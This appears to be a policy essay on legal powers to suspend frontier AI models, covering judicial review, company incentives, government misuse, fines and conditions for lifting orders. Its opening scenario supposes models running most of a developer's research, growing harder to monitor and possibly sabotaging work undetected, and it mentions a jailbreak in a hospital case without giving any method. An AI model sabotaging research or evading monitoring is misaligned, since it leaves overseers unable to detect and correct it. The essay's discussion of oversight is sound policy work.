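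### A danger that builds up over months

Suppose a developer lets its models run more and more of its AI research. Over a year, the share of experiments that staff review falls from 80% to 10%, and each new model is a little harder to monitor than the last. The company has had no accidents, but its researchers privately doubt that they could still detect sabotage.

California's standby power to cap automated research fits this case much better than an emergency shutdown, because the danger has not suddenly increased. The state might, for example, require staff to approve a minimum share of the experiments. There would also be time for a proper hearing, since three weeks in court is only about 6% of a year, so there is little reason to let an official impose a cap alone.

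Anthropic's procedure would work well here. Evaluators inside the company could see the trend, and the court could limit internal use or further work without restricting the public product. But the procedure's triggers would probably prevent a timely order. An attorney general would struggle to prove a near-term risk of catastrophe until the problem was far advanced, and the federal test of imminent harm is even stricter. Anthropic's June policy framework lists automated research as a risk because it could make other risks worse, yet the draft bill omits it from the causes that can justify an order, as 陈 points out.

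An official should be able to stop a model for a few days if people are in immediate danger, but should need a judge's approval to go beyond that. If the danger is developing slowly, the official should go to a judge first but shouldn't have to prove that disaster is imminent. It should be enough to show that the risk is serious and that waiting would make it harder to control.

### What the companies have to gain

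Anthropic's draft would have prevented the order that took its models offline in June. The Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that a bypass used to find a few software flaws was about to kill 50 people, and it would have been very unlikely to succeed. Anthropic's planned share sale gives it another reason to want a judge involved, because investors will pay more for a business that an official can't shut down by letter.

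Shakeel Hashim (2026), who writes about AI policy, argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill puts the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. After a backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

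The company's two proposals also differ on how auditors would be paid. In California, it suggested that developers pay into a state-run fund, which would pay the auditors. The federal draft would let a developer pay its evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition is weak, since evaluators would still want to be hired again. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, so it could remove part of the system Anthropic was recommending to Newsom.

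Huxiu's analysis adds that established companies can bear the cost of such rules more easily than newcomers. This criticism is weaker because Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would therefore not face the rules until it was already large.

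OpenAI's position also serves its interests. The company stopped training after the July break-in on terms it set itself, and under its plan no outside authority could have ordered it to stop.

None of this shows that the companies are wrong. Someone with no stake in AI might also want a judge to approve a shutdown, and Anthropic has a fair point that a law about kill switches alone could give officials false reassurance, since a switch is no use if nobody notices the danger in time. But when a company's proposed safeguard also protects its revenue, legislators should ask for evidence that a lower threshold would cause wrongful shutdowns.

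Governments also have a stake in which models stay available. In June, Governor Newsom announced a partnership to use Anthropic's AI in California's government (Chakraborty, 2026, *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI*). A state that runs its services on Claude might hesitate to shut Claude down, or might act more quickly against one of Anthropic's rivals. Having a judge review each order would help with the bias against rivals, but not with the reluctance to shut down Claude.

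### How a government could misuse the power

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk shows that the worry about misuse of the power to stop a model is realistic. A federal judge struck down the designation as retaliation, although an appeals court has upheld a related exclusion under another law.

The designation cost Anthropic government business but left its public service running. If the same officials had been able to switch Claude off, they could have threatened almost all of the company's income. A judge blocked the designation within weeks, but a company whose only product was offline might give in to a demand long before a court ruled.

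In March, California Governor Newsom told the state's technology department to review any new federal designation of this kind. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, if the department finds a designation improper, state agencies will get guidance so they can keep buying from the company. This limits the damage from a federal blacklist, but it can't restore a model that a federal order has shut down.

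*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies needs limits because it has few clear ones now, which puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. A company that expects punishment for criticising the government will criticise it less, even if the government never issues an order. The argument applies to procurement bans and export letters as much as to a shutdown power, so refusing to create that power wouldn't solve the problem.

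Supporters of a new power reply that governments will act with or without one. The lawyer Andrellos Mitchell told TechRound that the alternative to a legal power is "improvisation". The events of 2026 support this, since none of the laws officials used against AI companies set a standard for when a model is too dangerous to run. A company that receives an improvised order can't look up what evidence the government needs or what it must do before it can offer the model again.

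But even after Congress passed a statute, a president who found the new procedure inconvenient could still send an export letter. Anthropic's draft addresses this by making its procedure the only way the federal government can halt a frontier model. If Congress adopted both that rule and the draft's high threshold, the government would have no way to stop a model that was likely to kill 30 people. Congress should keep the single procedure and lower the threshold for short orders.

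Commentators also disagree about which institution to trust. Ryoji Morii, who runs a consultancy, told TechRound that officials can abuse a shutdown power that is too concentrated, but that one shared too widely is useless in an emergency. Rafael Sarim Oezdemir, a marketing executive, would give the power to a new international authority because he trusts neither governments nor industry bodies. Such an authority would be harder for a single president to pressure, but it would take a long time to set up and would need an American court or agency to enforce its orders against an American company.

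A national system can split the decision among technical staff who assess the danger, a senior official who signs the order, and a judge who decides whether it continues. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary only to consult two other officials, who serve the same president and can't block the order. The law should also disqualify any official who is negotiating a contract with the company, as the official who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment was.

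A shutdown order also needs strong enough enforcement to make developers comply. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying one. At that rate, a company just above the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it might prefer to pay the fine. The bill would also let the government go to court, and a judge's order would probably matter more to the largest developers than the fine.

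### How an order should end

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a good example of how to set conditions for lifting a suspension. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after two crashes in less than five months had killed 346 people. Its order gave no conditions for return because investigators were still working out what had caused the crashes. They found that flight-control software relying on a single faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. When the agency lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, it published the conditions for carrying passengers again. Airlines had to install new software that compared two sensors, change some wiring, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers. Pilots needed new training, including simulator sessions. Each requirement addressed a known fault or helped pilots deal with one,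 and inspectors could check it aircraft by aircraft.

An official who suspends a model may not know the cause of the problem on the first day. The first order should therefore last only a short time and list what investigators need to find out. The Kill Switch Act would help them by requiring the company to preserve the model's weights and activity records. A judge asked to extend the order could then require the government to name the fault, the test that the model and any successor must pass, and the person who will run that test.

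In the hospital case, the model might return once an outside tester had tried the posted jailbreak and 300 variations without success. The tester would need a deadline too, perhaps five days after the company submitted its fix, so that slow testing couldn't prolong the suspension indefinitely. If the deadline passed without a result, the government would have to persuade the judge to keep the model offline. Hospitals and security teams could get access before the general public, as some trusted organisations did with Mythos 5 in June.
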